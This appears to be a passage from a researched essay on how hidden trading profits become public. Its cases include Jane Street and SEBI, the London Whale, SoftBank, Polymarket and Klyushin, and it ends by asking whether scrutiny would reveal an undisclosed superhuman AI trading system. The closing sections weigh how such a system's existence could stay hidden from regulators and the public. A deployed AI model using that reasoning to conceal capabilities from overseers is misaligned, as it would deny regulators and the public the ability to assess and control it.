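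If the large profits began in January 2023, the public didn't hear of them for about fifteen months. The first public account was also incomplete. BQ Prime's *Jane Street's Trade Boosts Foreign Interest in Lucrative Indian Options Market* said it was unclear whether all of the $1 billion came from India.

Jane Street may have been wrong about why its profits fell. It blamed Schadewald and Spottiswood for more than $150 million of lost profit in February and March. Schadewald called this "impossible" and said the two had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. If his figure is right, Jane Street's lost profit was nearly forty times what they made. A new rival can cost an established firm more than the rival earns, because competition also improves prices for everyone else, but with a gap this large, something else had probably changed too.

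In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* reported the defendants' further objection that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results in the months after the traders left. Both claims could be true, because one strategy can weaken while the rest of a team does well. A trial might have resolved the question, but the parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal (2024).

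### How the regulator found out

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, opened its inquiry because of the press coverage. On 3 July 2025 it issued a 105-page order against Jane Street. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) attaches the full order. The order's chronology starts with two news reports from April 2024. One was Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), about Schadewald's reply to the lawsuit.

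The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) had records of the trades, so SEBI did not need the American court to supply them. The profit figures in SEBI's order come from NSE. Officials could also identify the trader easily. They first connected the accounts through the janestreet.com addresses the companies gave when opening them. Records of the profits, in accounts traceable to Jane Street, had therefore existed for more than a year before a news story prompted SEBI to look.

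In July 2024 SEBI asked the NSE to examine the trades, and in August Jane Street explained them to SEBI in writing. The exchange delivered its report on 13 November, and SEBI's surveillance department completed a separate review in December. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, both reviews reportedly found no proof that the trades had moved the index to benefit Jane Street's options, and recommended no further action.

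SEBI nevertheless set up a new team in December 2024. Its order cites as its reasons unusual volatility on the days when weekly index options expired, and a few traders who were taking by far the largest risks. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports that Jane Street's lawyer instead points to a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates, whose manager allegedly also met a senior SEBI board member in person. The complaint is not in the order's chronology. Both reasons could be true, since a complaint may have led officials to look harder at the data.

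The new team concluded by 4 February 2025 that Jane Street appeared to be breaking the rules. Two days later the NSE, on SEBI's instructions, warned the firm against large positions and certain trading patterns. Jane Street told a tribunal that it had stopped trading for a few weeks, then resumed because nobody would say what counted as "large". In May SEBI saw what it considered the same conduct again, and in July it banned the firm from the market.

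### Manipulation or arbitrage

SEBI put Jane Street's net gain in India between January 2023 and March 2025 at ₹365.02 billion, or about $4.3 billion. It called about $570 million in gains unlawful (Vishnoi, Hu and Chakraborty, 2025, *Jane Street curbed in India after $4.3 billion trading gain*). The $570 million came from 21 days of trading, including three in May 2025. The other 18 days account for roughly 12% of the $4.3 billion. SEBI said it still had to investigate the remaining days.

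SEBI, India's securities regulator, used profit to decide which of Jane Street's trading days to examine. It ranked the days by the firm's profit on options on Bank Nifty, an index of twelve bank shares, and took the thirty most profitable. It then narrowed the list to days when options expired and examined the trading minute by minute. SEBI based its case on the pattern of trades, and wrote that "trading profits by themselves are certainly not an indication of any illegality".

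SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, the most profitable day.

1. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth about $525 million. SEBI alleges that this held up the index.
2. During the same period, it used options to bet on a fall in the index. The bet was equivalent to a short position of about $3.9 billion, more than seven times the size of the purchases. By SEBI's account, the higher index made these options cheaper to buy and more lucrative to sell.
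3. From 11:49 a.m. it sold nearly all the shares and futures, which SEBI says pushed the index down and made the options position more valuable.

For every 1% fall in the index, positions of that size would gain about $39 million on the options and lose about $5 million on the shares and futures. Jane Street made about $88 million on options that day. Over the 15 days on which SEBI saw this pattern, the firm lost about $24 million on the shares and futures, which SEBI treats as the cost of moving the index. SEBI alleges that on the other six days Jane Street instead pushed the index in its favour shortly before options expired.

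Jane Street denies manipulation and describes its trades as ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling an equivalent where it is expensive. If small investors bid up options until option prices implied a higher index than share prices did, an arbitrageur would buy the shares and use options to bet against the index, as SEBI saw Jane Street do that morning.

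The size of the options bet is a problem for this defence. The two sides of an arbitrage normally match, but Jane Street's options position was more than seven times its position in the shares. Jane Street might have had trouble buying enough shares, because turnover in Bank Nifty options that day was 353 times turnover in the underlying shares. But the part of the options position that the shares did not offset was a bet on a fall, which arbitrage alone does not explain.

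SEBI's evidence that the purchases moved prices also has a weakness. Jane Street made about 23% of the purchases of ICICI Bank shares during its morning buying, yet the price fell from ₹994.20 to ₹987.75. SEBI added up the price change at each trade and attributed a rise of ₹1,652.85 to Jane Street and a fall of ₹1,659.30 to everyone else. Both sums exceed the share price. They show that Jane Street repeatedly paid more than the previous trade, but SEBI cannot use them to determine what the share would have cost without its purchases.

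Jane Street says the NSE had already reviewed 16 of the 27 months that SEBI's order covers. If those months were consecutive, they must have included at least twelve of the 18 disputed days, among them 17 January 2024. Officials at the exchange and at SEBI may therefore have looked at the same trades and reached opposite conclusions. Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025) reports that Jane Street made this argument to the tribunal in September 2025.

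Jane Street wants the tribunal to make SEBI hand over those reviews, its correspondence with the exchange, details of the Emirati complaint and full records of the orders. SEBI calls this a "fishing" inquiry and says it has already provided everything its order relied on, along with more than 10 gigabytes of other data. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026 (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). That decision concerns access to documents and will not settle whether Jane Street manipulated the market.

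The ban ended later in July 2025, when Jane Street put the disputed $570 million into escrow. Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* reports that SEBI's lawyer told the tribunal in October 2026 that the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could show it had not manipulated the market. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* reports that SEBI has also said its final order could be broader than the first. Jane Street and SEBI still disagree about where the profits came from, more than two years after they became public.

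### The London Whale and SoftBank

Jane Street's profits stayed hidden until a lawsuit exposed them, but some trades are so large that other traders notice them in prices. In early 2012 a London office of JPMorgan was selling insurance against company defaults, mainly through indexes, including one that covered about 120 American companies. Its portfolio grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Rival traders nicknamed the trader responsible, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale".

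Insuring companies through an index should cost about as much as insuring them one by one. JPMorgan sold so much index insurance that it became noticeably cheaper than the separate policies. If the separate policies cost an average of 1.2% a year and the index costs 1.1%, a hedge fund can buy $1 billion of index insurance, sell the same amount on the individual companies and collect $1 million a year. Hedge funds that looked for such price gaps had good reason to ask who was causing this one.

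Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal published Iksil's name in early April 2012, about fourteen weeks after the rapid growth began. Some of the funds betting against JPMorgan stood to gain from the publicity because it pressured the bank to close its position. A US Senate inquiry later found that JPMorgan's government supervisor had learned from the news how serious the matter was.

The press had exposed a JPMorgan position that was losing money. The portfolio had lost about $700 million in the first quarter, and the total loss eventually exceeded $6 billion. A few months earlier, the office that ran the portfolio had made roughly $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt. That profit attracted little public attention until reporters and investigators looked into the losses.

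SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, left a different kind of trace in August 2020, after buying call options (options to buy) on the shares of large American technology companies. A bank that sells such options usually buys some of the shares to protect itself, and buys more as the price rises. If it has sold options on a million shares, it might hold 400,000 at first and 600,000 after a rally. Heavy buying of options can therefore push up the share price.

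Options usually get cheaper when shares rise steadily. In August 2020 shares and options both became more expensive, and traders began to talk about a large buyer they called the "Nasdaq whale". They could not identify the buyer from prices alone, partly because small investors were also buying huge numbers of call options. The Financial Times named SoftBank on 4 September, citing people familiar with the trades, about a month after the heaviest buying had begun.

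SoftBank had reportedly spent about $4 billion on the options, which gave it exposure to tens of billions of dollars of shares. Its latest Form 13F covered holdings at the end of June, so it did not show the August purchases. The press correctly identified SoftBank as the buyer and reported that it was about $4 billion ahead on the trades at the time. But technology shares had already started to fall, and SoftBank's accounts later showed that the unit that traded listed shares had lost about $1.3 billion by the end of September.

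Reporters noticed the oil-futures trades of March 2026 because of a sudden burst of volume. Jane Street's options bets in India were also large, but the Bank Nifty options market is enormous, with more than 1.6 million accounts trading on 17 January 2024. Most of the people on the other side were small investors who had little chance of working out that one firm was behind the price moves. The Emirati hedge fund may have been an exception, if Jane Street's account of the complaint is right.

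### Profits on a public ledger

Polymarket settles its bets on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up a wallet's bets and winnings, but not its owner's name. At the Indian exchange, officials could trace the trader, but the public could not see the profit.

In February 2026 Wired reported on bets that Polymarket users had placed on events at OpenAI. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had searched the public records back to March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. It looked for signs such as a new wallet, little or no trading history and an unusually large bet. The events included product launches and Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023.

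Two days after Altman's removal, a new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again. Thirteen new wallets appeared in the 40 hours before OpenAI released its web browser in October 2025 and together bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome.

The pattern is suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how many new wallets bet the other way. If 27 other new wallets had lost money on the same question, the 13 winners would look unremarkable. A search through many accounts that starts with winning bets will turn up some that were merely lucky. The ledger also can't show whether the 13 wallets belonged to 13 people or to one.

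Wired also reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI had investigated the employee itself and told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. It did not publish the person's name or describe the trades, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 77 positions belonged to that employee. Employers have information that is not in any ledger, such as who knew a launch date in advance.

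A much larger case shows how an honest forecaster might look on a public ledger. In autumn 2024, observers noticed several Polymarket accounts making huge bets that Donald Trump would win the presidential election. The accounts had similar habits and sources of money, which suggested a single owner. The Wall Street Journal reported on them in October, about ten weeks after the owner started betting heavily. Some commentators suspected that the bets were meant to make Trump look more popular.

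Polymarket contacted the owner and said he was a French citizen with experience in finance. He told the Journal, under the name "Théo", that he simply thought the polls were wrong. After the election he said he had paid for surveys asking people how their neighbours would vote, because he thought Trump's supporters were reluctant to say they would vote for him. Analysts eventually linked him to eleven accounts that had made a total of about $85 million in profit.

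Strangers used the ledger to find the bets and add up the winnings, and similarities between the accounts helped them guess that one person was responsible. Polymarket disclosed his nationality, and he explained his method himself. If he had stayed silent, outsiders would have known how much he had won but not whether he was a forecaster, a manipulator or just very lucky.

### How long the secrets lasted

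The table shows how long it took the public to learn of the large trades or profits after they began. The starting dates are approximate.

| Case | Size | Time to exposure | First source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street in India | About $1 billion of profit in 2023 | About 15 months | Lawyers at a court hearing |
| London Whale | Portfolio of $157 billion, then losing money | About 14 weeks | Rival traders, through the press |
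| SoftBank | About $4 billion spent on options | About one month | Market talk, then people who knew of the trades |
| New wallets before OpenAI's browser launch | About $309,000 of bets | Bets visible at once; press report after four months | Public ledger, searched by Unusual Whales |
| Dismissed OpenAI employee | Not published | Unknown | OpenAI's own investigation, through the press |
| "Théo" on Polymarket | About $85 million of profit | About ten weeks, before he had won | Public ledger, then the press |

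This table omits trades that never became public, which makes exposure look more likely and faster than it is. If every secret trade had a 5% chance of coming out in any given month, the average trade would stay secret for 20 months. But after two years, 29% of the trades would still be secret, and those already exposed would have stayed secret for only about ten months on average.

The cases missing from the table probably also differ from the ones in it. Jane Street sued over its strategy, and hedge funds were betting against JPMorgan. A trader whose gains came in small amounts from millions of strangers, and whose staff never left for a competitor, would give far fewer people a reason to talk.

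## Whether scrutiny would reveal an AI system

An investigator who has a trader's name and account statements still has to work out why the trader kept winning. The investigator will probably consider more familiar explanations before a secret AI system, and most of those would leave distinctive evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A short record, or an account picked from thousands because it won | Gains that continue after the investigator starts watching |
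| Leverage | Large loans or options, and heavy losses when prices turn | A very high Sharpe ratio, which borrowing does not raise |
| Inside information | Trades shortly before announcements, and a link to someone who knew | Gains in markets that share no source of secrets |
| Manipulation | Prices that move with the trader's own orders and then return | Orders too small to move the price |
| False accounts | Statements that no broker or clearing house can confirm | Shares and cash at an independent bank |
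| An ordinary quantitative model | Research files, data and specialist staff from before the profits began | Results far better than similar firms achieve, with no such history |

An undisclosed AI system would produce most of the evidence that counts against the first five explanations. It would be much harder to distinguish from the sixth, because a superhuman trading program is also a quantitative model.

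### Testing a trader's story

False accounts are the easiest explanation to check, although the SEC failed to do so with Madoff. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) reports that Markopolos had told the agency that Madoff was "incredibly talented and/or lucky", using some unspecified process, or running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays old investors with new investors' money. Madoff's own statements could not settle which was true, but Benefits Canada reports that the clearing agency's records would have shown at once that he was trading far less than he claimed.

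The SEC also had a warning about Madoff from Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm whose own returns looked impossible. Renaissance had money with Madoff through another fund, and in 2003 its staff could not understand his strategy. SEC examiners later read the staff's e-mails, which led to a probe, according to Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004*. The staff had cited "totally independent evidence" that Madoff's trades were highly unusual, but Hedgeweek reports that the investigation came to nothing.

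The Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin told his bank that software was choosing his trades, but he and his partners were trading on earnings reports stolen from two companies that file such reports with the SEC for their clients. The group made close to $100 million from about $9 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Businessman Found Guilty in $90 Million Hack-to-Trade Conspiracy*.

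In April 2020 Saxo Bank asked a customer about his well-timed trades. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (2024) recounts that he credited an application called Preston, which supposedly collected public data and recommended what to buy and sell. The bank's staff were puzzled that a program designed for long-term performance was making large gains within days. When they later tried a demonstration version, it appeared only to display news and social media posts.

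The SEC had come across the scheme in a different way, according to emptywheel's *How the Government Proved Their Case against John Podesta's Hacker* (2023). It saw several Russians making large, improbable trades in clients of the same two filing companies and subpoenaed both companies, neither of which had discovered the hack on its own.

The trading records helped to distinguish theft from skill. The two companies handled 44% of earnings filings, but their clients accounted for 343 of Klyushin's 356 earnings trades, or 96%. A good forecaster would have no reason to prefer those clients. In every case where a record of a theft from one of the companies survived, he traded after the theft. He almost stopped trading on earnings once both companies had shut the hackers out. The group also lost nearly $10 million on trades unrelated to earnings, so its advantage did not extend to markets in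 general.

Klyushin's most impressive statistic, correctly anticipating about 85% of the larger earnings surprises, was less useful because a brilliant forecaster might have done the same. At trial his lawyer argued that he had relied on news and social media posts, The Express Tribune reports. The jury convicted him in February 2023, and an appeals court upheld his conspiracy and securities fraud convictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Russian's Conviction for $90 Million Hack and Trade Scam Upheld*.

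Faced with Saxo's request for a demonstration, the owner of a real AI system would have to either show the bank what the system could do or give a weak demonstration and leave the bank suspecting a crime.

### From odds of 1 in 1,000

An SEC economist testified that if Klyushin's trades had no connection with who filed the reports, his preference for clients of the two filing companies would arise less than once in a trillion times. The judge worried that jurors would commit the *prosecutor's fallacy* by treating that figure as the chance that he was innocent. She told them that the economist was not comparing the government's explanation with the defence's. The figure ruled out coincidence, but Klyushin could in theory have preferred a type of company that happened to use the two filing companies.

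To compare two explanations, an investigator needs Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under one explanation ÷ its chance under the other)

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for an undisclosed AI system against inside information. The trader then wins in many unrelated markets, such as wheat, Japanese bonds and the shares of small drug companies. Few insiders have sources in all of these, so the investigator judges such wins 100 times likelier with the AI. The odds become

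1/1,000 × 100 = 1/10

If an insider and an AI were the only two explanations, the chance that the trader was an AI would have risen from 0.1% to about 9%. But an established quantitative fund also trades in many unrelated markets and expects to make money in most of them. Suppose such a fund was as likely as an insider at the start, and would make money in this many markets half as often as the AI would.

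| Explanation | Weight before | Chance of such wins | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed AI system | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Inside information | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 2% |
| Established quantitative fund | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 98% |

The wins nearly rule out inside information as an explanation, but almost all of the probability it loses goes to the quantitative fund. The odds that the trader is an AI rather than a fund have only doubled, from 1:1,000 to 1:500.

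Even the factor of 100 may be too high, because inside information about seemingly unrelated markets can come from a single source. Klyushin traded on the earnings of 170 companies of various sizes in many industries, using information stolen from the filing companies' computers. If the investigator could not rule out a similar theft, the wins might be only five times as likely with an AI as with inside information, and the odds of an AI rather than inside information would rise only to 1 to 200.

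Other winning trades could better distinguish an AI system from an ordinary model. Most quantitative models learn from patterns that have occurred many times, so they have little data for predicting how a court will decide an unusual case. If a trader repeatedly predicted such one-off events correctly, and an AI system was 50 times as likely to do this as an ordinary fund, the odds that the trader was using an AI system rather than an ordinary model would rise from 1:500 to 1:10. The investigator would then have to reconsider whether the trader had inside information, and also consider whether the predictions came from human experts who are good at predicting courts.

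### Medallion

Renaissance's Medallion fund has made very large profits for decades, yet outsiders have learned little about how. From 1988 to 2018 it gained an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after them, according to CXO Advisory's summary of a paper by the finance professor Bradford Cornell. Before fees, $100 would have grown to $398.7 million if the fund had let investors reinvest their gains. The fund never had a losing year before fees, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*.

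The yearly returns before fees had a standard deviation of 31.7%. With an average risk-free rate of about 3%, this gives a Sharpe ratio of 2 and, over 31 years, a t-statistic of about 11, which rules out luck. Exposure to a rising stock market doesn't explain the returns either, because Cornell found that the fund tended to do better when the market did worse. He concluded that nobody had adequately explained its performance as a reward for risk.

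The fund's success was public by 2000, when the financial press was reporting that it had returned more than 35% a year since its launch. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* published its yearly results and a rough account of its method, in which programs find small statistical patterns in past prices and make huge numbers of trades based on them. Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. None of this would let a competitor rebuild the system, and Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) concluded that the fund offers "few (if any) investment insights".

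A US Senate subcommittee examined Renaissance's Medallion fund in 2014 because of its taxes. For more than a decade, the fund had bought options from Deutsche Bank and Barclays that paid out the gains on a basket of shares. The banks held the shares, but Renaissance told them what to trade, sometimes within seconds. Renaissance treated the profits as long-term gains, which are taxed at a lower rate, because it kept the options for more than a year. The subcommittee found the arrangement had sheltered about $34 billion of income, according to Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder to pay IRS billions in back taxes*.

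In 2021 current and former Renaissance executives agreed to pay up to $7 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties, and James Simons, the founder, agreed to pay another $670 million (Fox Business, *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay*). Outsiders have good reason to believe the profits were real, since people rarely pay billions in tax on invented gains. But to decide the tax question, officials needed to know who controlled the shares and how long the fund held them, not why its programs bought one share and sold another.

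Medallion also had no pension funds asking where its returns came from, because it was managed solely for friends and family, according to Reuters. Outsiders generally accepted "mathematical models" as the explanation, and they were probably right. But if Renaissance had secretly replaced some of those models with a superhuman system, the returns would have looked just as inexplicable to them.

### What officials can demand

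A regulator could learn much more than the public did about Medallion. The SEC can inspect the records of brokers and registered investment advisers without suspecting an offence, but it can't routinely inspect those of an AI developer that trades its own cash. To compel the developer to provide evidence, SEC staff need a formal order to investigate a possible violation. The order lets them subpoena messages, computer code, model documentation and sworn testimony. If the developer refuses, the SEC must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Witnesses may decline to incriminate themselves, but lying to the investigators is a crime.

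In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring some automated traders to keep their source code where officials could inspect it without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and the agency dropped the whole proposal in 2020.

Trading code might not reveal that an AI system was involved. Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that he understood firms were using deep learning to find trading signals and then putting those signals into conventional programs. An examiner who obtained such a program might find a few hundred lines of arithmetic and no sign of the system that devised them. If a large neural network placed the orders itself, the examiner would find billions of numbers. Hall's example is GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion parameters. Reading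 those numbers would not show how capable the model was, so the examiner would have to test it.

Messages and testimony would probably be more useful. Investigators in the Klyushin case recovered chats in which two of his partners discussed hiring an analyst who must not realise that the data was real. Investigators examining an AI developer could look for messages about the trading system, records of the computing power it used, and internal tests of its forecasts. If investigators also asked an engineer under oath who or what had written the trading program, a truthful answer would reveal the AI.

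If a firm told the SEC that an AI system had made its profits, the answer would normally stay inside the agency. SEC investigations are confidential unless they lead to a public case, and a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can go to prison. Staff who learned exactly how the profits arose but found no offence could close the file without telling the public.

The SEC may share its files with other government bodies that need them and promise to keep them confidential. These could include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates advanced AI systems, but securities law does not require the SEC to tell that office about a surprisingly capable trading system. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority may share confidential information only under specific legal exceptions, so its lawyers would have to find one that covered the AI Security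 Institute. In both countries, a securities official would first have to recognise that a lawful trading program mattered for reasons unrelated to securities.

### What supervisors ask about AI trading

Supervisors mostly ask whether a firm can control its trading programs. In the European Union, investment firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator, which can demand a description of their strategies, trading limits, risk controls and tests. The firms must also be able to cancel all their orders at once. Britain kept similar rules. American brokers must check orders against financial limits before sending them to an exchange, and FINRA requires people who design trading algorithms at its member firms to register and pass an exam.

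These rules apply to AI systems as they do to simpler programs, but they mainly cover financial firms. A developer that traded as a broker's client would usually fall outside them, although the broker would still have to control the developer's orders.

Hall argued that managers need to understand a complex model more deeply than a simplified account of its behaviour allows. If the model does something that account did not predict, "the buck stops with the manager". He also wanted built-in loss limits and a person with the power to switch the model off. These were his own views, and he was worried about market crashes, but a manager who met his standard would know a great deal about what the model could do.

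The SEC has also questioned firms' claims about AI. In March 2024 it penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for advertising AI capabilities they did not have, and its examination priorities for the 2026 financial year include the accuracy of such claims. A firm hiding a superhuman system would instead be understating its AI capabilities.

An opinion piece on Advisor Perspectives in July 2026 called for regulators to require information about AI agents' objectives, testing and trading limits. Regulators would then come closer to asking what a system can do, but this was only a proposal. The piece also described large financial firms as still hesitant to let AI trade freely.

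### Three traders with the same profits

An investigator should draw different conclusions from the same profits depending on who made them. The table gives odds, again illustrative, that the profits came from an undisclosed AI system better than any on sale rather than having any ordinary explanation.

| Trader | Odds before | How much likelier the profits are with the AI | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
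| Known quantitative fund | 1 to 1,000 | 2 times | 1 to 500 |
| New company with no history | 1 to 1,000 | 20 times | 1 to 50 |
| Frontier AI developer | 1 to 20 | 10 times | 1 to 2 |

A known fund has decades of research, hundreds of specialists and a record of earlier profits, so another good year needs no new explanation. Investors would probably credit a better model or a turbulent market.

A new company has none of this, so broad, steady success is more surprising. The investigator would look first at the founders. If they had left Jane Street a year earlier, they might have brought a strategy with them, as Jane Street alleged Schadewald and Spottiswood did. If they were AI researchers who had never worked in finance, and the company had bought little market data, a capable AI system would become a much more plausible explanation.

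A frontier developer's odds start much higher because it has the means to build such a system. Almost everyone would assume it was trading with some kind of AI. It would be harder to tell whether it had used a model that customers could already buy or a much better one that it had kept private. An investigator could give the public model the same data and compare its forecasts with the developer's trades. The test would have to use prices from after the model's training ended, because the model might otherwise have learned the outcomes in training.

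Employees who trade for themselves would first be suspected of insider trading, because they might know about their employer's next product or a large order for chips. Such knowledge could explain profits on technology shares, but profits on wheat and Japanese bonds would be much harder to explain that way. Their employer could then compare the times of the trades with its logs of who had used which model, without needing a subpoena.

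A connection to AI can also mislead people, since Aschenbrenner came from OpenAI but needed no secret system to make his fund's gains.

Former colleagues can reveal information that isn't in trading records, though Renaissance kept its methods secret for a long time. Its employees are bound by secrecy agreements, according to PWL Capital (2020). A CFA Institute review of Gregory Zuckerman's book about Jim Simons, the firm's founder, says Simons's early collaborators talked to Zuckerman partly because he was persistent and partly because they were more willing to talk near the end of their lives.

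An AI developer might find its secret harder to keep than Medallion's. A rival would need thousands of details to copy Medallion, but one sentence from an employee could reveal that a superhuman trading system exists. Medallion's staff had also grown rich from the fund and had little reason to expose it, while some employees of an AI developer might consider a secret system dangerous. If 50 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%. With three people it would be about 3%, so three employees trading for themselves could keep the secret more easily than their company could. These percentages are only guesses, and outsiders might not believe an anonymous claim about a superhuman trader.

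### Would "we use AI" be enough?

The answer "We use AI" would probably satisfy almost everyone. It is true, and by 2026 it is unremarkable because both trading firms and amateurs use AI tools. Qube gave a similar reply about its oil trades. The answer suggests a lawful source of profit, which is what brokers and securities regulators mainly want to hear, and the trading records would support it. Investors may ask even fewer questions. In May 2019 Klyushin told a partner about two clients' enormous gains and added, "They don't even ask why anymore."

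A year later, however, Saxo's staff noticed that the software Klyushin described did not fit the profits, and asked to see it. An investigator who suspects a hack or a leak has even more reason to insist on details, because a thief would also claim to have a clever program. SEBI was not satisfied with Jane Street's written explanation of its trades in India either. To clear itself, a developer would have to show that its system could make such forecasts from public data, and stronger evidence would reveal more about the system.

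Scrutiny is less likely to reveal an AI system at a known quantitative fund than at a frontier AI developer. Medallion went through a Senate inquiry and a tax dispute over billions of dollars without having to publish its method, and a fund with smaller profits would face less pressure. If a frontier developer attributed its profits to AI, competitors, investors and AI officials would want to know which AI it meant, and the developer would struggle to avoid answering once the profits were public. If only a securities regulator knew about the profits, it might never ask.
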